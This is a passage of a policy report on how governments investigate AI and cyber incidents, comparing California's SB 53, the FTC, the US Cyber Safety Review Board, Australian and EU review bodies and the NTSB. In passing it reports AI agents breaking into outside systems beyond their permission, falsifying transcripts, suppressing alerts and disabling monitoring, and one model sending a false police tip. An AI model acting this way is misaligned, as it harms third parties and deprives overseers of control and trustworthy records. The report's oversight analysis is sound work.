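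California's thresholds would probably exclude most of the known incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack killed or injured nobody and appears to have caused far less damage. The only category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, as the agents that falsified their transcripts arguably did. But the law counts such deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes evaluations designed to provoke the behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either side. The developer makes the initial decision about whether an incident qualifies.

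Milder incidents, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, fall well below the threshold. A lower threshold would bring in more reports of near misses, but also more trivial reports for officials to sort through.

Another gap in all three laws is that they require the developer to tell a government office but not the victim. Even a five-day deadline would not have obliged OpenAI to warn Services Australia. Other laws may require a company to notify people whose personal data it has exposed, but an agent can break into a system without reaching any personal data. The public learns little from the reports either. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

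### Gaps that legal powers cannot fill

A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it has refused to share, but not records that no longer exist, such as the agents' early messages that OpenAI says it erased when it reinstalled Artifactory. Legal action does help preserve the remaining records. Once a company expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, it generally has to keep relevant evidence, and deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

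Legal privilege also limits what even an enforcer can obtain, and OpenAI might invoke it to withhold some of CrowdStrike's work. Such claims sometimes fail. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers' lawyers a report by the security firm Mandiant on the bank's data breach. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any litigation.

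Enforcers also need people who can interpret the evidence they receive. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were hard to follow even for experienced AI researchers, and a lawyer looking for broken promises could easily miss what mattered. An attorney general can hire experts, but they will work on the questions the lawsuit raises. To win, Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's practices were unlawful or harmful, and he can do that without explaining which part of training made the agents so persistent.

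### The effect on candour

Safety investigators often argue that the threat of punishment makes people say less. California's complaint gives developers some support for this argument, because Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against the company. He cited its admission in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report it published a month later on the growing difficulty of supervising capable models. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is risky.

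The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it. A developer that does so gives information to a group co-led by the head of an agency that may sue it.

The companies kept disclosing incidents after investigations began. OpenAI announced its 100 notices and admitted the monitoring failures after California had opened its investigation. Anthropic reported the false police tip and other incidents on 9 October, after the FTC had said it was investigating AI developers. The companies may have expected investigators to find out anyway, in which case enforcement made them more open. But these disclosures came before California sued, so they do not show how developers will behave now that one of them is in court partly because of what it published.

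An earlier FTC investigation shows how legal pressure can lead a company to conceal an incident. In 2016 the agency was investigating a data breach at the ride-hailing company Uber, and Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified under oath. About ten days later he learned of a second breach, which affected some 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Although the FTC could compel testimony, it learned of the second breach only a year later, after new management at Uber disclosed it. The FTC's power to compel testimony may have given Uber a reason to hide the breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation, which gave security chiefs at other companies a personal incentive not to conceal breaches from investigators.

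Employees may have more to fear from the company than from the government. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Duball. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, but outsiders lack the details to judge whether it was right. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell invited investigators.

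Unlike METR, a law enforcer can make it easier for these employees to talk by issuing a subpoena. An ordinary confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering a valid subpoena, and the witness can truthfully tell an employer that there was no choice. SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not list outside evaluators as protected recipients. The benefit is smaller for a witness who fears personal blame. Such a witness will probably consult a lawyer first, and may refuse to answer questions if the answers could lead to criminal charges, a right that companies do not have.

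The case for sanctions is that, when disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes its failures attracts lawsuits and bad headlines, while one that hides them may face no consequences. In an open letter to EU leaders, several policy organisations and researchers pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the Commission to build the capacity to check those declarations and to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Without such checks, the threat of punishment mainly affects developers that disclose their failures.

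How much enforcement discourages candour therefore depends partly on what it punishes. The EU's fines for misleading answers and SB 53's penalty for failing to report punish concealment rather than the incident itself, as did the penalties American authorities imposed on the robotaxi company Cruise for withholding information about a crash. In his lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI both of running dangerous experiments and of misleading the public about them. If a court imposed heavy penalties only for the experiments, other developers would have a reason to test more safely, but also to keep quiet when a test went wrong.

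## The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined major cyberattacks for the US government from 2022 to early 2025. Unlike the law enforcers, it could not fine companies or force them to hand over documents. Its best-known review raised much the same problem as an AI incident does, because hackers had exploited Microsoft's product and Microsoft held most of the evidence.

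### A part-time board inside a government department

President Biden created the board in May 2021, after Russian state hackers broke into several government agencies through SolarWinds, an American software company. The White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) called on the government to examine what happened in any major cyber incident and apply the lessons. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), said the board would have leaders from government and industry and would make "concrete recommendations".

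The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran it. CISA's director could appoint up to 20 members, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*, but the board had 15. Eight were officials from bodies such as the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense, and seven came from the private sector, including executives from Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, was deputy chair.

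The board's members all had other jobs, and the board did not pay them. Private-sector members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. The board had no dedicated budget. ProPublica reported in 2024 that it had no full-time staff, although Silvers had said in May of that year that DHS was adding career employees. The board also had no subpoena power, which only Congress can grant.

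The board's reports went first to the secretary of homeland security and the president. Herr (2024) writes in his Senate testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, that the public version could include non-public information only with permission from those concerned. As written, this rule resembles OpenAI's right to redact the METR and Redwood Research report.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The first review, published in July 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in millions of computers. The board found that the flaw had not led to any significant attack on critical infrastructure and made 19 recommendations. Herr recalls that commentators mostly praised the report, though some thought the board had started so soon that its work was closer to emergency response than review.

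The board's second report, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that had tricked its way into several large companies. This choice was less popular because the industry and other government bodies were already studying the group. However, when the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against criminals who take over other people's phone numbers, its chair credited the report's recommendation.

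Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company and had co-written a proposal for a similar board, criticised both reviews as too shallow at a Senate hearing in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024, hearing transcript). She said the two reports amounted to telling people to install software updates and use better login checks, which everyone in the field already knew to do. She wanted to know where each organisation's procedures had broken down. The board's next report did much more to identify such failures.

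### How hackers read the government's email

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the intrusion affected 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The hackers got into the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

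When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, which identifies the user to other services. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the email service accepts any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, so they could forge tokens for any user. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for company and government mailboxes too. The key and the flaw together let the hackers read essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

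The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the hack on 15 June. It was able to because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written their own alerts for unusual activity in that log. They contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices, and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June.

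Other victims depended on Microsoft to tell them what had happened. Customers without the premium licence had no record of past access to their mailboxes, and Microsoft could not supply one because it had not collected the data. The Commerce Department asked for Microsoft's internal logs but received only some. CISA tried to re-create the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key. In Britain, government investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices to test a theory based on early advice from Microsoft that turned out to be wrong. The most useful evidence from outside Microsoft was a copy of a server the hackers had rented, which the US government obtained from the hosting company through a legal order.

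### What the board asked for and found

DHS announced the review on 11 August 2023. The board requested briefings and written material. Twenty organisations took part, including Microsoft, several victims, the FBI, security firms and rival cloud providers such as Google, Amazon and Oracle. Microsoft gave long briefings in person and by video, and answered follow-up questions in writing. The board's leaders believed that Microsoft had answered everything "to the best of its ability".

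The rivals' evidence let the board judge whether Microsoft's failures were avoidable. Replacing signing keys regularly is good practice because a stolen key then soon stops working. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys infrequently and by hand until 2021, when it stopped altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys. Google had rebuilt its identity system after a 2009 attack by hackers whom investigators link to the same group, and it now replaced keys automatically where possible. The board recommended eight technical protections, each already used by at least one major provider.

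A company investigating itself, or investigators it had invited, could hardly have made this comparison, because the company's rivals would not have described their defences to them.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based these conclusions on management decisions as well as technical faults. It made 25 recommendations, including that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a reform plan with specific dates, that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs, and that CISA check each year which protections the big providers had adopted and name any that refused to answer.

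Microsoft agreed to carry out every recommendation that applied to it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features and tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. Few outside investigations have led a large technology company to promise this much without a court order.

### How Microsoft came to correct its explanation

The board also investigated what Microsoft had told the public. On 6 September 2023 the company published a blog post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump, which contained the key because of a software error. The snapshot had then moved from a secure network to Microsoft's ordinary corporate network, where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account with access to it. Microsoft admitted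 that it had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable explanation and wrote that its technical investigation had concluded.

Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and had shown only that one could have existed. It told the board this in an interview in November 2023 and said it was considering a new or updated post. It also told the board that the errors were "not material".

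The board disagreed. A company that does not know how it lost a key may have left the gap open. Microsoft's customers believed the company had found the cause, and they were judging their own risks on that basis.

The board asked again in writing. Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations about an update would reveal information protected by attorney-client privilege, and that it would reassess the post when its investigation was complete. After further questions, it told the board on 5 March 2024 that it would publish an update "in the near future". A week later it added a correction to the original post, which acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. The correction came more than six months after the post and four months after the interview. The board's report is dated 20 March.

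The board could not order a correction, but it knew the post was wrong and was about to publish a report. The timing suggests that this persuaded Microsoft to correct the post, though the company might eventually have done so anyway. Although Microsoft cooperated, the report still included the embarrassing remark about materiality and the answer about privilege.

But the method was slow. From November to March, the board knew that Microsoft's customers had the wrong explanation, and it pressed the company in private while customers kept relying on that explanation. An investigator that publishes only a final report needs a way to issue urgent corrections before that report comes out.

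### Why Microsoft cooperated

Silvers thought companies cooperated because they saw the board as "giving everyone a fair shake", as Federal News Network quoted him. The board's inability to impose penalties probably helped too. But Microsoft also had strong commercial reasons to take part. The US government was a victim of the intrusion and an important customer, and the board's members included the Pentagon's chief information officer and the government's chief information security officer. Refusing to answer them would have been risky for any company that sells software to the government. The board could also have published a report without Microsoft's help, using evidence from the State Department, the FBI and Microsoft's competitors.

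In Pell, Silvers and Patja's *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (2024), a podcast interview, Silvers acknowledged that some of the firms that hackers had attacked refused to provide information for an earlier review. An AI developer that sold little to the government, and whose incident had left few traces outside the company, could refuse with much less risk than Microsoft.

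### What the board could not determine

The board never learned how or when the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had listed 46 possible explanations, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption, and was still investigating them nine months later. It had no direct evidence but suspected a link with a 2021 break-in by the same group, mainly because that was the group's only other known intrusion into its network. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys or started reading email before 15 May, the earliest date Microsoft published. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

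A subpoena would not have helped with most of this because Microsoft did not have the records. The board therefore recommended that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. AI developers could follow a similar rule for the transcripts and settings of their own test runs.

A subpoena might have helped the board check what Microsoft told it. Most of the report's footnotes about events inside the company cite a meeting with Microsoft or its written answers, and nothing in the report suggests that board members searched Microsoft's systems. Many other footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized", so readers cannot tell who supplied the information. Wheeler told senators that the real answers usually lay "about three layers deeper" than what companies seemed to be giving the board. The board learned that the crash-dump story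 was unsupported because Microsoft admitted it. If Microsoft had stood by the story, the board could still have asked for evidence and noted its absence, but it could not have searched the company's systems itself.

### Competitors as investigators

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that it was "a mistake" to put a company's competitors on a board reviewing it. He warned that other companies might be less cooperative than Microsoft had been.

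DHS replied that its rules already dealt with this. Members had to declare their assets and sources of income, and government ethics lawyers looked for conflicts before each review. Members had to step aside if a review examined products made by their employers or their employers' competitors, or if they had a financial interest in the matter. Adkins and two other private-sector members withdrew from the Microsoft review, as did two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI. Each agency sent one replacement. DHS would not say why the officials had withdrawn. Twelve members took part, eight from government and four from outside it.

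Smith's complaint was therefore weak in Google's case, since its executive did not work on the report. But Adkins's replacement as deputy chair was Dmitri Alperovitch, the chairman of a think tank. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* also describes him as a co-founder and former chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor that the board interviewed. The rules, as DHS described them, concerned members' employers and current financial interests, so they did not cover former jobs. There is no evidence that Alperovitch's former job affected the findings, but a company that disliked them could easily raise it.

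Recusal also cannot keep competitors' interests out of the evidence. The board compared Microsoft's practices with those that Google, Amazon and Oracle had described in briefings, and all three gain if customers lose confidence in Microsoft. The comparison was still valuable, and the board would have had trouble making it without those briefings.

The government members had a different conflict of interest, because their employer was a Microsoft customer. They might have been angry with a supplier that had exposed their colleagues' email, or unwilling to admit that the government depended too heavily on it. DHS could not exclude every official with such a connection and still have a board.

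Herr replied that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the technology to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members with no other employer, and a list of qualified substitutes for those who had to withdraw. This would have preserved more of the board's expertise than continuing with fewer people, as the board did when private-sector members withdrew from the Microsoft case.

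### SolarWinds and the choice of cases

Biden's order told the board to begin by reviewing SolarWinds, the attack that led to its creation, but the board never did. DHS leaders, with the White House's agreement, assigned it Log4j instead. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds and that he wanted the board to work where there was more to learn.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first found that the board had not done what the order required, and in a draft it recommended that DHS tell the board to carry out the review. DHS objected that the order's 90-day deadline had been "unachievable" and that a review now would duplicate earlier work. The GAO relented and recorded the requirement as fully implemented. In place of the review, it accepted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside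 its footnotes, and a secret National Security Council review that the GAO had not read.

DHS had a reasonable case for starting with Log4j, which was a new and widespread danger. Its claim that others had studied SolarWinds thoroughly is much weaker. The Russian hackers had used a flaw in a Microsoft product, and a whistleblower told ProPublica that Microsoft had known about the flaw for years and declined to fix it. None of the government's published studies had examined Microsoft's handling of the flaw, and the GAO had studied the attack without contacting Microsoft.

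The critics in ProPublica's report went further and argued that a proper SolarWinds review might have prevented the Chinese intrusion of 2023. DHS answered that the two attacks were quite different and that a review of one would not necessarily have uncovered the weaknesses behind the other. Nobody can settle that dispute now, and the stronger criticism is that the public never got an official account of Microsoft's part in SolarWinds, one of the worst espionage attacks on the US government.

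Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, suspected that DHS had avoided a review of SolarWinds because it would have exposed serious negligence by the government. Herr mentions that possibility and also the possibility that the board could not have obtained the evidence without a subpoena. Both explanations are speculation, but the board's structure invited Wyden's suspicion because DHS chose the board's cases and was also responsible for protecting civilian agencies' networks.

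Silvers told Pell and colleagues that the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA could assign a review, and that DHS had published the criteria they used. The president could also convene the board. Its members could not choose cases themselves. Published criteria make a bad choice easier to criticise, but they would not have helped the board's members if they had wanted to investigate DHS itself.

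### The proposal for subpoena power

DHS recognised some of these weaknesses. In April 2023 it asked Congress to establish the board in law, with guaranteed funding and the power to issue subpoenas, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. The proposed legislation, DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would also have given the board permanent staff and let it open a review on its own initiative by a two-thirds vote.

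Under the bill, the chair would first ask a company for information. If the answer was inadequate, only the board's federal members could vote on a subpoena, and two-thirds of those voting would have to agree. These members would consider whether they could get the evidence another way and whether a subpoena might interfere with law enforcement or diplomacy. A company that still refused would face a lawsuit by the attorney general, and a court could punish it for contempt. The board could not subpoena government agencies, so this power would not have addressed Wyden's concern.

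The bill would also have given companies a reason to cooperate without a subpoena. Regulators could not have used information against a company if they had obtained it solely through the company's voluntary answers to the board, and litigants could not have used those answers as evidence. Subpoenaed information would have had neither protection. Courts hearing claims for damages could not have admitted the board's reports as evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which uses the company's own publications against it, instead gives companies a reason to be less frank.

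At the Senate hearing in January 2024, while the Microsoft review was under way, the three witnesses disagreed about the proposal. Wheeler thought the board as it stood "absolutely should not have subpoena power", because its industry members could seem to be using a subpoena against rivals and its officials could seem to be regulating indirectly. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators, and thought that agency should have subpoena power.

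John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Google, called the idea premature. CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that would require companies to report major incidents, and Miller wanted to see what those reports would contain. He also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with companies, and doubted that excluding private-sector members from the vote would remove the appearance of a conflict.

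Herr replied that a subpoena was an ordinary tool of investigation and need not be hostile when the body issuing it could not punish anyone. He compared mandatory incident reports to the labels on a set of folders, and the board's work to the contents. His argument is the better one, because a notice that an incident has occurred rarely explains why it happened, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer an explanation.

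Silvers later defended the safeguards in the bill and said that members of both parties liked the board's work. He gave differing accounts of how urgently the board needed subpoena power, telling one interviewer that it had not yet needed a subpoena and another that some companies had refused to cooperate. By mid-2024, nobody had sponsored or introduced the bill.

### The dismissal of the members

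On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, sent a memo ending all memberships on the department's advisory committees. TechTarget reported that the memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it applied to the board's members. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), the memo also removed the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board.

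The dismissals stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's fourth review before the board could finish it. The review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had penetrated American telecommunications companies.

Stephanie Pell had raised this danger with Silvers eight months earlier, pointing out that a new administration could stop enforcing the executive order. The new administration removed all of the board's members during a review without repealing the order, which is still in force according to a Lawfare article by a former Biden official who helped create the board.

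The 2023 bill would have given the board more protection, though perhaps not enough. It would have required DHS to maintain a board with permanent staff, and required the board to write a report on any review it began. But the secretary would have appointed every member, and the bill did not limit the secretary's power to dismiss them. A new secretary could have removed everyone working on Salt Typhoon and chosen replacements with other views. To prevent that, a law would also have to restrict the reasons for dismissal, or give the investigation to career staff who stay when the leadership changes.

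When the *Lawfare* article appeared, the Trump administration had not appointed new members. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, November 2026) still described the board as disbanded. Puri's newsletter is strongly critical of Trump and is not an authority on the board's legal status, but the board appears to have had no members since January 2025. Other countries have adopted the idea, beginning with Australia.

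## Cyber incident review in Australia and the European Union

Australia and the European Union have both put cyber incident reviews into law, which the United States never did for its board. Neither seems to have carried out a review yet, so their rules are the only basis for judging them. The rules are still informative because lawmakers had to settle questions that the American board left to voluntary cooperation, such as what happens when a company refuses to hand over documents.

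The American board inspired Australia's, according to Lawfare. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* created the Cyber Incident Review Board to find out what contributed to serious incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. This part of the Act took effect on 29 May 2025. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, set out many of the details in the *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025*, which he made under the Act.

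### How an Australian review begins

Referrals to the board can come from the minister, the National Cyber Security Coordinator (who leads the government's response to major incidents), any organisation affected by the incident, or any member of the board. The board must consider every referral but can decline it. Services Australia could therefore have referred the Medicare breach, and a board member could have done so even if the government preferred to avoid it. Members of the American board could not choose a case themselves.

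The incident must then pass one of three tests. It must have seriously harmed Australia's stability, defence or national security, or been likely to; have involved new or complex methods that Australia needs to understand to be much better prepared; or be of serious concern to the Australian people. The Medicare breach did little known damage, but it would probably pass the second test and arguably the third.

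An AI incident must also count as a cyber security incident, which broadly means unauthorised access to computers or interference with them. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police through an ordinary web form probably would not qualify.

The board cannot begin a review until the incident and the immediate response are over and the minister has approved the terms of reference. A minister could therefore block an awkward review or approve only a narrow one, but nobody may direct the board's work after that approval. The department's annual report must state how many times the minister refused, but it need not name the incidents.

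The board must also delay a review that would prejudice an investigation or court case about an offence. In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). If police investigated, a safety review might have to wait for years while other developers repeated the same mistakes.

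### Members and outside experts

The minister appoints a chair and between two and six other standing members, each for up to four years. They need a background in a field such as law, cybersecurity or crisis management, and must hold or be eligible for a clearance to see secret information. According to the Australian Government's *Cyber Incident Review Board Established*, the first seven members include people from the telecommunications company Telstra, Boeing Australia and NBN Co, which runs the national broadband network. A member with an interest in a case must disclose that interest, and must stay out of discussions and decisions about the case unless the other members agree otherwise.

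For each review, the board chooses specialists from a part-time Expert Panel to work with the chair and at least one standing member. An AI case would depend heavily on these specialists, because standing members are not required to know about AI. The terms of reference can require particular expertise, but panel members need the same security clearance as the board. Australia normally grants clearances only to its citizens, though the rules also accept equivalent foreign clearances that Australia recognises. Many of the people best able to interpret an AI agent's transcripts work abroad, often for developers.

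A minister can dismiss a board member only for reasons listed in the rules, such as misbehaviour, incapacity or a conflicting job. The minister therefore could not dismiss the whole board with a single memo, which is what happened in Washington. But because these reasons are in the rules and not in the Act, a minister could rewrite them, though parliament could reject the change.

### From a request to a demand

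The board's chair can request information from any person, company or government body likely to have it, but nobody has to comply. If the chair has requested a document from a company involved in the incident, the chair can then issue a notice requiring the company to produce it, with at least 14 days to do so.

A notice can compel only documents, so anyone, including a developer's staff, could refuse to answer the board's questions. The board also cannot issue notices to government bodies or their employees. In the Medicare case, it could demand documents from OpenAI but could only ask Services Australia how the agency had secured the portal and handled OpenAI's warning.

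The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice is 60 penalty units, or about A$20,000 at the 2025 rate. Courts can normally impose up to five times as much on a company, or roughly A$100,000. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models worth several times that amount. The Act also excludes the usual rule that each further day of refusal is a separate breach, so the penalty does not grow. Courts can grant injunctions under the Act, and defying a judge would be riskier for a company than ignoring the board.

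A company can withhold a document without penalty if producing it would harm national security, intelligence work, a law enforcement case or the administration of justice. These exceptions don't include commercial secrecy or legal privilege, but Australian courts generally assume that a law preserves privilege unless it clearly removes it. A developer could therefore probably withhold its lawyers' advice, and perhaps some of the work outside experts did for those lawyers.

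### Secrecy, blame and the courts

OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report. In Australia, the board's chair decides what to redact, and must remove information if publishing it could, for example, damage national security or endanger someone. The chair must also remove anything that would "unreasonably" disclose confidential or commercially sensitive information, so the chair can leave in a company's secrets when there is a good enough reason. The minister and the prime minister receive a separate report with the missing material and the reasons for removing it.

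The board must give the minister a draft report and may show it to companies for comment. It must then publish the final version. In the report, the board may not apportion blame, provide the means to determine liability, or name individuals without their consent, but it can include facts from which readers might draw their own conclusions. In a review of the Hugging Face attack, it could set out what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June and what they advised, but it could not call them negligent. These rules would also have made it hard to publish the American board's judgement that the Microsoft intrusion "should never have occurred".

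In return, Australian courts cannot admit what a company gave the board as evidence against it, except in a few situations, such as a prosecution for lying to the board. The protection covers even documents the board obtained by notice, whereas the American bill of 2023 would have protected only voluntary answers. The Act also bans using the information to enforce the law, but it makes an exception for crimes, so the information might still help the police find other evidence. This part of the Act does not expressly stop someone suing the company from relying on the published report, whereas the American bill would have kept such reports out of claims for damages.

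### After the Medicare breach

The government announced the board's members in early May 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. At the start of December, the Department of Home Affairs' *The Cyber Incident Review Board* listed no reviews, and the department was still inviting experts to apply for the panel. The board must announce a review as soon as practicable after deciding to hold one, so it has probably not opened any, including one into the Medicare breach. Someone may still have referred the breach to the board, since referrals need not be public.

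The government instead commissioned a "rapid review" in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with five other bodies, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia had been slow to notice OpenAI's warning, so it was helping to review its own performance.

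On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which has since become public, criticises both OpenAI and the government. It finds that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in timing and method. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure how novel it was. The review mainly concerns how Australia responded and should prepare, so it cannot replace an investigation of why the agent broke in.

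One recommendation is that the Australian government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government plans a new AI safety regulator and independent checks of the most advanced models. Legislation may follow in 2027.

Some of the details became public through parliament. OpenAI admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In November, after a request from a senator, a minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Information Age also quotes OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, in which the company said the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server.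 To check that account, an investigator would want the portal's logs and the agent's transcript. The board can ask Services Australia for the logs and, at least formally, can demand the transcript from OpenAI.

### The EU's review mechanism

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since 4 February 2025, assigns incident reviews to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA can open a review only at the request of the European Commission or EU-CyCLONe, a network of national authorities that manage cyber crises. The member states concerned must also approve, so a government that fears embarrassment can stop a review.

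The incident must be "significant" or "large-scale" under EU cybersecurity law. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to an organisation, or considerable damage to other people. A large-scale incident overwhelms one member state's ability to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. As in Australia, an AI incident that does not compromise a computer system would probably not qualify.

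ENISA carries out the review with the support of national incident response teams. It consults governments, industry and, where appropriate, the organisations affected, and those it consults must disclose conflicts of interest. But the Act gives ENISA no power to demand documents or punish a refusal, so a developer could decline to take part or provide only the information it chose to.

ENISA's report covers the main causes, the weaknesses involved and the lessons. It goes to the Commission, the member states concerned, EU-CyCLONe and the network of response teams. ENISA may choose to publish a version, but it can include only reliable public information and anything else the states concerned agree to release, so readers might learn little beyond what was already in the press.

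ENISA does not appear to have published any review under the mechanism, and there is no public sign that anyone requested one after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. ENISA can complete a review without publishing anything, so the lack of public information is weaker evidence of inactivity than it is for the Australian board. The Commission has so far pursued both developers under the AI Act, which lets it compel answers.

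National governments want to keep control over security, and the EU got them to agree to joint reviews by letting them decide which reviews go ahead and largely what the public sees. If a wider group of countries, with less trust between them, set up an international body to investigate AI incidents, they would probably demand at least as much control over its investigations.

### Evidence held in another country

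OpenAI holds the logs and the model behind the Medicare breach in the United States. If a similar breach happened in Europe, ENISA could only ask the company for such evidence. Australia's board has a stronger legal claim to it, because the Act applies outside Australia and a company whose agent carried out a break-in was presumably "involved" in it. Australian law defines a document broadly enough to include electronic records, so a notice could cover the logs, the agent's instructions and its transcript.

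The board would have much more trouble getting the model. A lawyer could argue that the files containing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are documents too, but the board cannot make a developer run the model for investigators or let them test it. A copy of the weights would be dangerous to store and of little use without the right software, computers and staff. Anthropic learned most about its own break-ins by rerunning the model with altered evidence, which an investigator with only documents could not do.

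If OpenAI refused a notice, Australia might struggle to enforce it. American courts generally do not collect other countries' fines, so the penalty would mainly put the company's Australian assets at risk. The board could send the notice to a local subsidiary instead, but the subsidiary might not have the records or any right to get them from its parent. Police can use treaties to obtain evidence from abroad in criminal cases, but the board cannot because it does not investigate crimes. A criminal investigation might also force the board to suspend its own review.

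A foreign developer would also gain less from the board's promise to keep its evidence out of court, because that promise binds Australian courts but not American ones. OpenAI is already defending a lawsuit in California, and its lawyers could reasonably worry that a frank account written for the Australian board would be used as evidence there.

In practice, Australia depends on developers wanting to keep its goodwill, as OpenAI evidently did after the Medicare breach. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. That could also bring some of the evidence and staff within reach of an Australian notice. For now, most of what an investigator would need from OpenAI or Anthropic is in the United States, where a federal investigator with the right powers could demand it.

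## The US National Transportation Safety Board and its party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can demand evidence from companies. It looks for causes and ways to prevent a repeat, and does not assign blame. The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do the same for cyberattacks, but without the power to compel evidence. People who want tougher investigations of AI incidents often point to the NTSB, including one of the LessWrong critics of the METR and Redwood Research report. Some American bills on AI borrow its design.

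The NTSB is an attractive model partly because others usually act on its recommendations. It had made more than 12,000 by 2007, and about 83% had led to acceptable improvements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The NTSB also has decades of experience with a problem that AI incidents share, since the company that built the machine usually understands it best and has the most to lose from the findings. In what the NTSB calls the party system, that company's engineers work on the investigation under the NTSB's direction.

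### Independence and legal powers

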